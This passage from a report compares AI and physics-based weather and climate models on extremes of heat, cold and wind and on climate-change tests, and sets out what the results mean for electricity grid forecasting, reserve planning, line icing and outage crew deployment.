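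Depending on lead time, 39 to 45 percent of the heat records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for GenCast. On 19 July 2022, London was hotter than every physics-based member had forecast, even 12 hours ahead.

Even a perfect ensemble would have some misses of this kind. In the example with a mean of 38 °C, all members of a perfect 50-member ensemble would be below the outcome in about 28 percent of the cases in which the record was broken. WeatherNext 2 also had a slight advantage because it had 64 members and the physics-based ensemble had 50. But neither factor comes close to explaining the whole gap between the two ensembles.

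Wessel and colleagues also scored the forecast probabilities on all days, so that false alarms counted as well as misses. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome (1 if it occurred, 0 if not). In forecasts of records three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 24 percent better than the physics-based ensemble. Its probabilities also closely matched the overall frequency of records, while records occurred 48 percent more often than the physics-based ensemble predicted.

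Most weather services correct a physics-based ensemble statistically before they issue a forecast. Wessel and colleagues applied a simple correction based on forecasts from 2018 and 2019, and the share of records above every ensemble member fell to between 9 and 16 percent, about the same as for WeatherNext 2. But the corrected ensemble predicted records about 40 percent too often, and its Brier score improved by only 14 percent. An operator choosing between products should compare the AI ensemble with the corrected physics-based forecast it would buy, over which the AI ensemble has a smaller advantage than it has over the uncorrected one.

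The advantage also shrinks at weather stations. At 5,778 stations, 50 to 52 percent of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62 to 63 percent for the physics-based ensemble. Demand forecasts often use station weather, as ERCOT's do in Texas, so these figures may be more useful to a power company than the grid-cell figures.

Van Velthoven and colleagues, also in an October preprint covering 2022, compared four AI ensembles with ECMWF's at lead times of two to ten days, both at the record and well beyond it. They measured distance beyond the record in units of the local year-to-year variation in the monthly extreme. Their score covers both the probability of exceeding a threshold and the size of the excess. Two days ahead, the AI ensembles scored 18 to 34 percent better than ECMWF's at the record and 55 to 62 percent better two units beyond it.

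The evidence for that growing advantage is thin. Only 28 heat readings in the year were two units beyond the record, and some of them probably came from the same heatwave. Much of the gain also came from days without such heat, when the AI models raised fewer false alarms. The physics-based ensemble predicted these extremes more than eight times as often as they occurred in ERA5. WeatherNext 2 did worse than that ensemble on the heat records that did occur, by 3 percent at the record and 18 percent at the largest margin above it.

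Avoiding false alarms matters when forecasting rare events, but it does not help an operator on the day a record is broken. Some of the false alarms may be an artefact of the data. The records are defined from ERA5, and ECMWF's current model has a slightly different climate from ERA5's, so the same forecast can count as a record against one dataset but not the other. In Wessel and colleagues' data, ERA5 contained about 623,000 heat records for 2022 and the operational analysis about 796,000, but only 317,000 were in both. This probably helps explain why their study found that the physics-based ensemble forecast too few records, while the other study found too many forecasts of the most extreme heat.

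*Forecasting the European heatwaves of May to July 2026* (Magnusson, 2026) examined live temperature forecasts for London Heathrow on 26 May and the area around Angers, France, on 24 June. In both cases, the short-range forecasts from ECMWF's AI model were warmer than the physics-based ones and closer to the observations. ECMWF has long known that its physics-based model underestimates the peaks of heatwaves but has not found the cause. However, the AI model was too warm over Germany, and its six-hourly output is too coarse to capture the day's highest temperature.

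A grid operator has good reason to add an AI ensemble to its hot-weather forecasts, particularly when its current physics-based forecast has run too cool. The evidence does not yet support relying on the AI ensemble alone, because most of the evidence comes from one year and the results for record-breaking weather depend on which data the forecasts are checked against.

### Cold

Cold matters especially to grids that can lose generation as demand rises, as Texas did in February 2021. Wessel and colleagues did not test cold, so the ensemble evidence for cold comes from Van Velthoven and colleagues. In their two-day forecasts, all four AI ensembles scored 34 to 41 percent better than the physics-based one at the cold record, and 20 to 42 percent better at two units beyond it.

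The cold result is stronger than the heat result in one respect, because the AI ensembles did better on the extremes that occurred. WeatherNext 2's average penalty on the 203 such readings was 0.38 °C, about half the physics-based ensemble's 0.74 °C. But the study covers one year, and its grid cells, about 165 kilometres across at the equator, are too large to resolve a frost hollow or a cold valley.

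*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a November review of 73 papers, describes two studies of the Texas freeze that reached different conclusions. Huang and colleagues found that Microsoft's AI model Aurora matched the American physics-based model one day ahead but fell increasingly behind it by day seven. Pasche and colleagues found that GraphCast and Pangu-Weather were better than HRES at several lead times. The two studies used different AI models and different physics-based models, so they may both be right. An operator cannot tell from either result how a current AI ensemble would have forecast the freeze.

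The timing of a cold front can matter as much as its lowest temperature. In December 2022, a front crossed the American High Plains and temperatures fell by more than 34 °C in 12 hours. Three to four days ahead, AI models predicted the front's time and place better than the operational physics-based models, which moved it too slowly. But the AI models forecast a more gradual temperature drop than the one that occurred. Schumacher and colleagues, whose study the review describes, suspect the AI forecasts got the timing right because they moved the front at a typical speed. An operator preparing for such a front could use the AI forecast to decide when plants need to be ready, but should allow for heating demand to rise faster than the forecast temperatures imply.

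Results for cold are weaker at longer range. The review cites a study of forecasts more than two weeks ahead for the western United States. Data-driven models were better than physics-based ones on average but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, a weakness that a high average score would not have shown their users. An operator can use AI ensembles as a second source for cold forecasts, but it has less evidence to rely on than for heat and should test them on past cold spells in its own region before cutting any margin.

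### Wind, storms and rain

Wind is the hardest of the three for AI models. Temperature changes fairly smoothly from place to place, but the strongest winds in a storm may cover a small area, and a forecast that averages over possible storm positions underestimates their speed. Ensembles should reduce this problem because each member can keep a sharp peak in wind speed.

The AI ensembles helped only in part. In forecasts made two days ahead for wind at the record level, three of the four that Van Velthoven and colleagues tested scored 16 to 19 percent better than the physics-based ensemble. The fourth, a small version of GenCast, scored 29 percent worse. In ten-day forecasts for wind two units above the record, WeatherNext 2 and another AI ensemble scored about 5 percent worse than the physics-based one. Only ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics-based ensemble at every margin and lead time. A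 buyer can therefore infer little about how a product handles strong wind from the fact that it is an AI ensemble.

Regional studies in the review found similar differences. Over Norway, an AI model called Bris forecast strong winds better than ECMWF's global model, but it was worse than a regional physics-based model at forecasting the strongest winds. In Windstorm Poly, Bris missed the highest winds near the storm's centre. In California, AI models matched global physics-based models for wind at station height but did clearly worse than a high-resolution regional physics-based model.

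An AI model can forecast a tropical cyclone's position well and still underestimate its winds. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, another October preprint, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, on storms from 2025. For about 90 percent of the 41 storms they could score, FGN gave the storm's actual position a higher probability than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But FGN and GenCast both tended to underestimate peak winds in the first days of the forecast, while the physics-based ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference on average. The AI ensembles' spread was also miscalibrated. A utility on a hurricane coast could use an AI ensemble to decide where to send repair crews, but it should take the maximum wind from another source.

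Rain affects hydropower and can flood equipment. The review found mixed results for rain, and most of the studies tested point forecasts. In Bangladesh, GraphCast had the smallest average rainfall errors but gave more false alarms for extreme rain than two physics-based models. GraphCast predicted the location of the record rain in Henan, China, in July 2021 better than HRES but underestimated the total. The large studies of record weather left out rain, so operators have no comparable global test for it. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because ERA5's rainfall data have large regional biases.

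### New to one place or new everywhere

None of these record tests fully settles whether AI models can extrapolate. A record temperature in London may be ordinary in Madrid, and the training data of a global model include Madrid's temperatures. The atmosphere can also be in a state unlike those in the training data without breaking a record anywhere.

Sun and colleagues (2025) trained an AI model, FourCastNet, on data without strong tropical cyclones, then tested it on Category 5 storms, the most intense class. It forecast them poorly. Messori and colleagues note that a much simpler network had failed in the same way in 2019, on a set of three equations that are chaotic like the weather. The network reproduced the system almost perfectly when trained on all of it, but did very poorly in any part that the researchers had withheld.

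However, Sun and colleagues also found that GraphCast and ECMWF's AI model predicted the 2024 Dubai rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the highest amount in the training data for that region. The researchers attribute this to similar weather systems elsewhere in the training data, and call the effect "translocation".

Together the two results suggest that an AI model can forecast weather that is new to one place if something similar has happened in another, but may fail if its training data contain nothing similar. An operator cannot easily tell in advance which kind of weather is coming. Training the models on extremes simulated by physics-based climate models might help, but Messori and colleagues describe this as largely untested.

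The same review concludes that physics-based models still lead on record-breaking events, which seems to contradict the October preprints. Much of the disagreement comes from the review's scope. It excluded preprints, and only a handful of its 73 papers dealt with records, the largest being the study of point forecasts by Zhang and colleagues. The review also says that the published literature largely lacks independent tests of AI ensembles. The preprints begin to fill that gap, but peer review could still change their conclusions.

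### Whether AI models fail together

The value of buying several AI forecasts depends on how closely their errors are correlated. In the record tests, Zhang and colleagues checked whether each forecast exceeded the record, and found that these yes-or-no results were positively correlated across all the AI models. The researchers conclude that the models tend to make errors on the same events, possibly because they were trained on the same data.

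This test is weaker than it may appear because two good forecasts would both follow the actual weather, so they would agree even if their errors were unrelated. The direction of the errors is better evidence that the models share a bias. All three AI models underestimated the records, so averaging their forecasts would not remove the error.

Newer models may also share errors. ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of tropical cyclones. FGN and GenCast both trained first on ERA5 and then on ECMWF's operational analyses, which have stronger winds, but the storms they predict are still about as intense as those in ERA5. Chalumeau and colleagues see this as a sign that ERA5 still influences the models. Wessel and colleagues similarly found that AI models take on the temperature biases of their training data.

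A physics-based forecast is therefore likely to add more to a set of AI forecasts than another AI model would. Over the South China Sea, Pangu-Weather underestimated strong winds in the lowest part of the atmosphere while ECMWF's physics-based model overestimated them, and combining the two took advantage of these opposite errors. ECMWF is working on a hybrid ensemble that steers its physics-based model towards the large-scale patterns in the AI forecast. This could combine good timing with realistic peaks, but it would make the physics-based and AI forecasts less independent.

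### Which mistake costs more

Which forecast is best also depends on what an operator can do with it. The reserve rule is one case of a more general rule that precautions are worth their cost when the probability of the event is higher than the cost-loss ratio, which is the cost of the precautions divided by the loss they would prevent.

*GenCast* (2023) gives the example of heatwave relief supplies that cost 5 percent of the harm they would prevent. A 7 percent chance of record heat is therefore enough to make sending them worthwhile, but an official who saw only the point forecast of 38 °C would not send them.

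*Assessing The Real-World Economic Value of Weather Forecast* (Olivetti, Messori and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to HRES and ECMWF's AI model. In some southern European cities, HRES predicted more of the extremes, so it was more useful when precautions were cheap relative to the possible loss. The AI model raised fewer false alarms, so it was more useful when precautions were expensive. Grid reserve is usually cheap relative to the possible loss. In the earlier reserve example, the ratio of cost to loss was 0.003, so an operator should accept many false alarms to avoid one missed extreme.

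At such a low ratio, a point forecast of either kind may be of little use. *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, a 2026 preprint, measured the value of forecasts of unusually warm conditions one day ahead. A point forecast was useful only to users with a ratio between about 0.06 and 0.56. An ensemble was useful from 0.01 to 0.71, because each user could choose how small a probability to act on. These events were far more common than records, but the reserve ratio is below both ranges, so the tail must still be estimated separately, even with a good AI ensemble.

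## AI climate models tested on conditions they were not trained on

Planners deciding how many power plants a region will need in 2040 use climate models to estimate how often severe weather will occur. An AI climate model, often called an emulator, is a neural network that simulates years of weather with far less computing than a physics-based model needs. *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (Clark, Arcomano and colleagues, 2026) reports that one recent emulator simulates about 775 years a day on a single graphics processor.

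An AI climate model can work in nearly the same way as an AI weather model. ACE2, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle, also moves forward in six-hour steps, according to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025). A 15-day forecast takes 60 such steps, while a 46-year simulation takes about 67,000. The starting state stops affecting the result long before the end of the simulation, which instead follows the conditions its users supply, mainly sea temperature, sea ice, sunlight and sometimes carbon dioxide (CO2). As with any climate model, only the statistics of the result are useful.

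AI climate models are hard to check. In *The Algorithmic Planet*, Michalak and Platt (2026) point out that today's forecast can be tested against tomorrow's weather, and that grid operators measure actual demand and renewable output. Climate models cover decades, and the observational record is too short to test them in the same way. A climate projection for the 2040s can be checked only once, after planners have already used it, whereas a daily forecast can be checked 365 times a year. Researchers therefore test climate models on recent years withheld from training, or raise the sea temperature in the model and compare its response with that of physics-based models.

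### Tests with a warmer ocean

The largest comparison so far is the AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP). *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight AI climate models from six groups. The rules called for training on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2014 and withholding data from 2015 to 2024. Each model received the observed sea temperatures and sea ice but no CO2 values, and ran five times from late 1978 to the end of 2024.

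Most of the models reproduced the average climate of ERA5 more closely than AM4, a physics-based model from NOAA, although AM4's developers had not fitted it to ERA5. The AI models had more difficulty with trends. Google's NeuralGCM, DLESyM from the University of Washington and NVIDIA, and the two ArchesWeather models captured the extra warming of 2015 to 2024 fairly well, but ACE2, NVIDIA's cBottle and the University of Maryland's MD-1.5 captured less of it.

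The groups then raised all sea temperatures by 2 °C and by 4 °C. In physics-based models, this warms the land more than the sea. NeuralGCM and DLESyM produced much the same result. In the ArchesWeather models the land warmed, but not more than the sea. In ACE2, cBottle and MD-1.5 the land cooled. A planner who used one of these three models to study a hotter future could conclude that demand for air conditioning would fall.

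In *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models* (2025), Zhang and Merlis examined more quantities in earlier versions of three of the models. They ran each model for ten years with normal sea temperatures and ten years with the sea 2 °C warmer, and again used AM4 for comparison.

| Response to a sea 2 °C warmer | AM4 | NeuralGCM | ACE2 | cBottle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warming over land | Stronger than over sea | Stronger than over sea | Mixed warming and cooling | Too weak |
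| Global rain and snow | Increase | Increase | Increase | Increase |
| Heaviest daily rain in the tropics, per °C | +4.6% | +3.8% | +3.1% | +4.5% |
| High-altitude westerly winds | Stronger | Stronger | No clear pattern | No clear pattern |
| Sunlight reflected to space | Small decrease | Not available | Small decrease | Large decrease |

The models' predictions of rain and snow were the most reliable under the new conditions. Zhang and Merlis suggest that the training data already contain the links between temperature, humidity and rain, so the models can apply them in a warmer atmosphere. This is encouraging for hydropower planning, although a model can get the global total right and still be wrong about the rainfall in one river basin.

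The results were weaker for wind and sunshine. AM4's surface westerlies moved towards the poles, but NeuralGCM's and cBottle's changed little. ACE2 reflected more sunlight over most land, which would usually mean more cloud and less solar power, while AM4 reflected less. AM4 may not be right, because physics-based models also disagree about clouds. In cBottle, the extra sunlight absorbed exceeded the extra heat lost to space, which would cause runaway warming if the sea could respond.

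NeuralGCM probably did better because it uses a physics-based core to calculate large-scale air movements and neural networks for the rest. But the core cannot be the whole explanation, because DLESyM has no such core and still warmed the land plausibly. The version of NeuralGCM with rainfall eventually became unstable on three types of graphics processor, and Zhang and Merlis had to run it on different hardware.

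A uniform jump of 2 °C is also an artificial test. Henn and colleagues warn that failing it may be only weak evidence about a model's usefulness in a climate close to today's. For a ten-year plan, the missed warming of 2015 to 2024 is probably more worrying.

### Learning the wrong cause

Sea temperature and CO2 rose together over the historical record, so a model trained on that record can link warming to the wrong one. Clark and colleagues showed this with an earlier version of ACE2 trained on output from a physics-based model. They let sea temperatures rise as observed from 1980 to 2020 but held CO2 at its 1979 level. The air near the surface should have warmed almost as much as when CO2 also rose, because the sea largely controls its temperature. In the AI model it warmed by only about 0.3 °C.

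AIMIP withheld CO2 to prevent this kind of shortcut, and ACE2 then missed part of the warming trend. An earlier version that received CO2 had matched the trend, so a good match with the past does not show that a model has learned the right cause. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that hiding some inputs during training, combined with removing global averages, improves results on climates unlike those in the training data.

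Clark and colleagues used a physics-based model to produce nine five-year simulations in which the sea warmed by 1 °C a year and CO2 jumped to a random level every 30 days. They added data from these runs to the usual training data. When they raised the sea temperature by 4 °C, the new AI model matched the physics-based model's warming pattern with an error of 0.22 °C. It needed 90 simulated years of training data, compared with about 132 for the earlier version.

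This is good evidence that more varied training data can correct the cooling over land. But the new model was trained to reproduce another model, and Clark and colleagues note that it inherits that model's biases. Long runs can also fail without warning. The new model was stable for 1,000 years in three of four climates, but in year 506 of the fourth, water almost vanished from the stratosphere and the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C in about eight years. A planner who used weather from the later centuries of that run would have planned for a climate produced by a fault.

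### How wide is the range of weather?

The range of climate conditions matters more to a grid than the average. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (Landsberg, McAfee and colleagues, 2026) compared five of the AIMIP models with five physics-based models over 1979 to 2014. The standard deviation of monthly land temperatures between runs of the same model was about 1.54 °C for the AI models and 1.69 °C for the physics-based models. The AI models also differed less from one another, by 0.85 °C compared with 1.48 °C for the physics-based models.

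The AI models therefore produced milder extremes. On average over land, the temperature threshold for the hottest 1 percent of months was more than 1 °C lower in the AI models. Landsberg and colleagues attribute 86 percent of this gap to differences in the response to outside conditions, which is mostly the seasonal cycle.

Compared with ERA5, the AI temperature range was somewhat too narrow, while the physics-based range was too wide by a larger amount and had too many warm extremes. This comparison favours the AI models because they were trained on ERA5. Monthly averages are also a poor guide to the few hours that strain a grid. Henn and colleagues found that the AI models typically underestimated day-to-day variation by 2 to 10 percent for most quantities other than rain, while AM4 often overestimated it.

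### Projects closest to a "super-model"

The European Union's Destination Earth programme may come closest to the popular idea of a climate super-model. ECMWF is building its "digital twins", detailed simulations of the planet that many users can consult. One covers extreme weather over the next few days, and another climate over several decades. The twins rely mainly on physics-based models with a resolution of several kilometres, so they do not depend on AI extrapolation the way an emulator does. But a bias in a widely used twin would still reach all its users.

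AI developers are also joining separate models. SamudrACE links ACE2 to an AI ocean model, so it can run without prescribed sea temperatures. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) notes that SamudrACE was trained on a simulation of the pre-industrial climate with constant outside conditions, which makes it unsuitable as it stands for planning in a warming world. Ai2 says future phases of AIMIP may include such coupled models. A German project called WOW plans to link AI models of weather, climate and local impacts such as floods through their internal data representations. It has six million euros for five years, according to *AI Earth System Model integrates climate and environmental simulations for enhanced forecasting* (Schreiber, 2025).

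In the narrower technical sense of "supermodeling", climate models exchange information while they run, so each can correct the others' errors before they grow (*Supermodelling*). Scientists usually combine climate models by averaging their results after the runs have finished. *Supermodeling* (Schevenhoven, Keenlyside and colleagues, 2023) gives an overview of supermodeling.

*Dynamically combining climate models to "supermodel" the tropical Pacific* describes a supermodel that connects two atmosphere models to one ocean model. The ocean model receives a weighted average of the heat and other exchanges that the two atmosphere models calculate, and a machine-learning algorithm chooses the weights that minimise errors in sea temperature. This suppressed a common error in which climate models produce two tropical rain belts in the Pacific instead of one. The Norwegian research unit BCPU reports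 that another supermodel reduced average errors for some quantities without degrading the simulation of large-scale patterns such as the North Atlantic Oscillation, which strongly affects Europe's winter wind.

The models in a supermodel synchronise, so the differences between them no longer show how uncertain the result is. A planner estimating risk would still need separate models, or several different supermodels, to see that uncertainty.

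### From climate data to a capacity decision

Planners use climate data in the form of weather years, each a record of temperature, wind and sunshine, usually hour by hour. They convert these into electricity demand and wind and solar output, then run a proposed set of power plants through every year and count the shortages. Forty years of real weather may contain only four one-in-ten-year winters, while an AI climate model can supply thousands of synthetic years. The extra years reduce the effect of chance but don't correct the model's bias. If the model makes cold spells too mild, the estimate of shortages will still be wrong, even with 10,000 years of its weather.

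German planners worry about a *Dunkelflaute*, a spell with little wind or sun. *Assessing the risk of future Dunkelflaute events for Germany* (2025) used generative AI to add local detail to the output of several global climate models, then mapped the risk that wind and solar output would stay below 6 percent of its maximum for 48 hours. Under both a lower and a high emissions scenario, the climate models differed from one another by about as much as their average differed from the past. Planners who relied on different climate models could therefore reach quite different conclusions.

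Suppose such a spell hits a country with 200 GW of wind and solar plants and a steady demand of 60 GW. At 6 percent of capacity, the plants supply 12 GW, so other sources must supply 48 GW for two days, or about 2,300 GWh. Batteries that can deliver 48 GW for four hours hold only 192 GWh, about 8 percent of that. The country would need other plants, long-duration storage or imports to cover most of the gap.

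The length of low-output spells therefore matters as much as how often output is low, and a model can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose 10 percent of days have low output. If each day is independent of the last, a spell of at least five such days occurs about once in 300 years. If a low day has a 60 percent chance of being followed by another, such a spell occurs about twice a year. The original cBottle generates each moment independently. For AIMIP, its developers added a correlation over time that halves every 24 hours, but Henn and colleagues do not expect this to reproduce real weather dynamics. cBottle's output would therefore be a poor basis for deciding how much storage to build.

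Converting the model's output to power adds further uncertainty. ACE2 gives wind at 10 metres above the ground every six hours, whereas large turbines stand around 100 metres high and planners usually need hourly values. *Which wind and solar modelling choices matter?* (2026) found that choices in modelling wind and solar power change the estimated energy available during European wind and solar droughts, and the power system that planners would design. In some cases the effect was comparable to the difference between weather years.

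The reserve rule also gives a rough estimate of what a biased tail costs. Suppose, as before, that new capacity costs $100,000 per megawatt per year and unserved energy costs $10,000 per megawatt-hour. The cheapest system is then short of power for an average of 10 hours a year. If hourly net load follows a normal distribution with a mean of 40 GW and a standard deviation of 8 GW, the planner needs 64.4 GW of dependable capacity. The table shows the effect of climate data that make the standard deviation 5 percent too small or too large.

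| Estimated spread of net load | Capacity built | Hours of shortage a year | Unserved energy a year | Extra cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too small | 63.2 GW | 16.5 | 38 GWh | $37 million |
| Correct | 64.4 GW | 10 | 22 GWh | None |
| 5% too large | 65.6 GW | 6 | 13 GWh | $27 million |

The extra cost is the net of plant costs and the cost of unserved energy. Real net load also varies with the hour and the season, so a 5 percent error in weather variability would usually cause an error of less than 5 percent in the overall spread of net load. But the yearly average understates the harm of building too little, because most of the additional shortage would probably fall in a few severe winters.

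### Why the error stays hidden

A planner who underestimates the risk of extreme weather may not notice the error for years. Suppose the climate data imply that a dangerous winter comes once in 20 years, but it really comes once in 10. The chance of a decade without one is 60 percent on the planner's estimate and 35 percent in reality. A decade without a dangerous winter is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was right, and a single dangerous winter could be chance.

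However, at this loosest level of connection, the delay also gives planners time to correct the error. They can repeat the study with newer models and recent weather before they close old plants or approve new ones. They can also run an AI climate model over past decades and compare the number and length of its low-wind spells and cold snaps with those observed. If the estimate is too low, they can keep an old plant open or add storage while they build something more permanent.

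That time is useful only if someone checks the estimate against an independent source. If neighbouring countries all plan with the same super-model, and it underestimates the severity of a cold, windless week for all of them, each may count on imports from the others that week.

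## From errors in the weather to errors in megawatts: backtests and operating forecasts

A small error in a weather forecast can become a large error in megawatts. The power in wind varies with the cube of its speed, so in moderate wind, a wind speed forecast that is 10 percent too low understates a turbine's output by about 27 percent. In stronger wind, when the turbine is at full output, the same error may make no difference. Researchers therefore can't judge a power forecast by the weather model's score alone. They have to test the weather model and the conversion to power together, and they mostly do so on past weather.

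### How a backtest works

In a backtest, researchers run a forecasting system on past dates using only the information available at the time. To test a forecast for 16 January 2024, for example, they supply the data that had arrived by the 15th and compare the forecast with what happened. They then move forward a day and repeat. Hong and Lee (2026) tested forecasts of California's electricity demand this way in *Reliable Grid Forecasting*. They began with 180 days of data, made a 48-hour forecast every day, and retrained their models every 90 days on all the data up to that date.

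A backtest is misleading if information from after the forecast date leaks into it. Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026), in *Forecast Lead Time and the Timing of Crew Deployment*, leaked some on purpose to measure the effect. They predicted which US counties would have storm outages, partly from the previous three days' rain, because trees fall more easily in wet soil. For a forecast made on Monday for Saturday, the correct input is the rain in the three days before Monday. But if researchers match rain and outages by date, the software gives no error message, and the model receives the rain from Wednesday to Saturday, which may come from the storm it is supposed to predict.

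They scored the predictions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for catching outages without raising many false alarms. Five days ahead, a model that used only ground conditions such as soil moisture, snow and tree cover scored 0.078 with the leak and 0.037 without it. A model that used only the weather forecast scored 0.063. The leak therefore made ground conditions look more useful than the weather forecast. Without it, they were less useful than each county's past outage rate, which scored 0.047.

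AI weather models can leak test data in another way. If an operator replays 2015 with a model trained on weather up to 2017, the training data includes the storms used in the test. Even without a leak, researchers can inflate their results by trying many models on the same test year and reporting the best one.

### Demand forecasts that look safe

Hong and Lee found that the largest tenth of errors in their demand forecasts were more likely in very hot or very cold weather, but the link was weak. The correlation between temperature and the size of the error was 0.16, so temperature accounted for less than 3 percent of the variation in error size. The average error was only 3.4 percent larger above 30 °C.

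Adding weather data helped some models far more than others. For forecasts 24 hours ahead, it cut the average error of the PowerMamba model from 7.31 to 3.68 percent of demand, but PatchTST's error fell only from 4.89 to 4.72 percent. The effect also varied by location. A third model's error fell from 8.43 to 6.61 percent in the San Diego area but rose from 4.29 to 4.52 percent for the California system as a whole. Hong and Lee also report an error of 7.89 percent for the third model on the whole system without weather data. Against that baseline, adding weather data would give a large improvement instead of a slight loss.

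They also compared the benefit across seven US grid operators and found that it again varied with the model and the region. *Benchmarking State Space Models, Transformers, and Recurrent Networks for US Grid Forecasting* (2026), a companion study, covers six of these operators in its main tests and adds the seventh, in the windy central states, for the weather tests.

The California study used weather observations from stations, so its results do not include the errors of a real weather forecast. When Hong and Lee added random temperature errors of about 2 °C, PowerMamba's average error rose only from 3.68 to 3.69 percent. But random noise may be too easy a test, because a real forecast that misses a heatwave can be too cool for many hours in a row.

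Their most useful finding for operators concerns what they call "fake safety". They measured the reserve each model would need, as a percentage of its forecast, to cover demand in 99.5 percent of hours. They then retrained the models with more weight on extreme outcomes, and in some versions also penalized forecasts that were too high.

| Model and training | Average error | Reserve needed | Average bias | Share of forecasts too high |
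|---|---|---|---|---|
| iTransformer, ordinary training | 9.34% | 28.70% | +109 MW | 49.4% |
| iTransformer, more weight on extremes | 10.08% | 13.83% | +1,862 MW | 78.8% |
| iTransformer, with penalty added | 5.04% | 15.18% | +456 MW | 61.6% |
| PowerMamba, ordinary training | 3.95% | 12.91% | +371 MW | 61.6% |
| PowerMamba, with penalty added | 9.01% | 7.42% | +2,027 MW | 93.8% |

The second row cuts the reserve requirement by about half, but a higher forecast offsets roughly half of that saving. If the original forecast for some hour is 25 GW, reserve falls from about 7.2 to 3.7 GW while the forecast rises by about 1.75 GW, so the total capacity that the operator must have ready falls by only about 1.7 GW. The penalty largely corrected this in iTransformer, but PowerMamba ended up forecasting too high almost all the time. An operator comparing two products should therefore ask for the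 bias along with the reserve figure.

### Ice on Québec's power lines

A general weather model does not predict ice on a particular power line. Bodnar, Rousseau-Rizzi and colleagues (2025), in *A Weather Foundation Model for the Power Grid*, adapted one to do so for Hydro-Québec, Quebec's electric utility. They took a large AI weather model from the company Silurian AI and trained it further on the utility's own measurements, including wind from 65 masts near wind farms and ice from 14 stations on high ground. The training data covered 2016 to 2023, and the test began in January 2024. The researchers work for Silurian AI and Hydro-Québec, so the test was not independent.

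The adapted model's average errors were 15 percent smaller than those of ECMWF's physics-based forecast for temperature and wind, and 35 percent smaller for rain and snow. Some of this gain may come from the local measurements, which a utility could also use to correct a physics-based forecast.

The results for rime, the ice that forms when supercooled droplets freeze on contact, are more novel. Bodnar and colleagues write that utilities lack reliable forecasts of it. The model scored 0.72 at predicting whether any rime would form in the next 24 hours, on a scale similar to the one in the outage study. A physical formula scored 0.53, even though it used reanalysis data that no forecaster would have had in time, and a forecast based on past frequencies scored 0.37. The model was much less reliable at predicting the exact hour. It was only modestly better than past frequencies at predicting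 ice at wind farms, scoring 0.73 against 0.62. Hydro-Québec doesn't measure ice on the blades directly, so the researchers inferred it from lost output.

Bodnar and colleagues also give a rule for acting on the forecast, which adds the effectiveness of the action to the cost-loss ratio. The utility should send a de-icing crew when

chance of ice > cost of the crew / (share of the loss the crew can prevent × loss)

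If a crew costs $20,000 and can prevent 40 percent of a $1 million loss, it is worth sending when the probability of that loss is above 5 percent.

In November 2024, rime brought down a transmission line from the Romaine hydroelectric complex. In a replay of those days, the model gave a high chance of ice at one nearby station from 16 November, about three days before the collapse. At another station 11 kilometres away, where there was less ice, the probabilities mostly stayed low. This is encouraging evidence that the model can distinguish between nearby places. But a case chosen afterwards cannot show how often false alarms would have sent crews out.

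### Where to send repair crews

Golkar and colleagues tested a decision as well as a forecast. Storm damage to local lines, not a shortage of generation, caused most of the outages in their study, but utilities face a similar timing problem. They borrow repair crews from one another before a large storm, and a utility that asks early gets more crews but has to place them using a less accurate forecast.

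The researchers used archived forecasts from two AI weather models, GraphCast and FourCastNet, to predict outages in 2,491 US counties. They trained the outage model on data from 2022, adjusted it on data from 2023 and tested it on data from 2024. For the six-hour periods with the worst outages, they placed imaginary crews in the 10% of counties with the highest predicted risk. They measured how much of the outage burden fell in those counties, basing the burden on the fraction of homes without power in each county.

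| How the crews were placed | Share of outage burden in those counties |
|---|---|
| Forecast 24 hours ahead | 35.6% |
| Forecast 72 hours ahead | 31.6% |
| Forecast 120 hours ahead | 23.8% |
| Past outage rates only | About 19% |
| Perfect foresight | 89.3% |

Three days ahead seems to be a reasonable time for a utility to request crews. A utility that waited until the last day would need to get roughly 83 percent of the crews it requested (plausible range 63 to 100 percent) to do as well as one that asked three days ahead and got them all. The benefit of waiting is clearer if one counts only outages that are just beginning.

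The forecasts of outage severity were overconfident in the worst storms. Ranges that should have contained the actual severity 90 percent of the time did so 86 percent of the time overall, but only 48 percent in tropical cyclones. The researchers had set the ranges using data from 2023, when no major hurricane hit the US mainland, and tested them on 2024, when three did. A utility that checked only the overall figure would have had little warning that the ranges were so unreliable in tropical cyclones.

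A better weather model might not improve these predictions much. The AI models' winds were typically 8.5 percent weaker than ERA5's. When Golkar and colleagues replaced the forecast winds with ERA5's in a simple wind-only model, its score rose by about 15 percent. Adding gusts, which the forecast archive lacks, raised it by about another third. Maia, Castro-Camilo and Browell (2026), in *Probabilistic forecasting of weather-driven faults in electricity networks*, cite similar evidence from a model used in the northeastern United States. Most of that model's error came from predicting damage from the weather.

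Maia and colleagues also ran one of the few live trials. From October 2024 to March 2025, engineers at Scottish Power Energy Networks received forecasts of network faults up to four days ahead and found them reliable enough to inform decisions. The forecasts used a statistical model and ECMWF's physics-based ensemble, so the trial supports giving engineers probabilities but provides little evidence about AI weather models.

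### Solar forecasts in a control room

Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses an AI forecast every day. NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain* describes how its control room uses Quartz Solar, which forecasts solar output up to 36 hours ahead, to help decide how much reserve to hold. The non-profit company Open Climate Fix built Quartz Solar. Its main model combines satellite images with physics-based weather forecasts, so most of the AI comes after the weather model.

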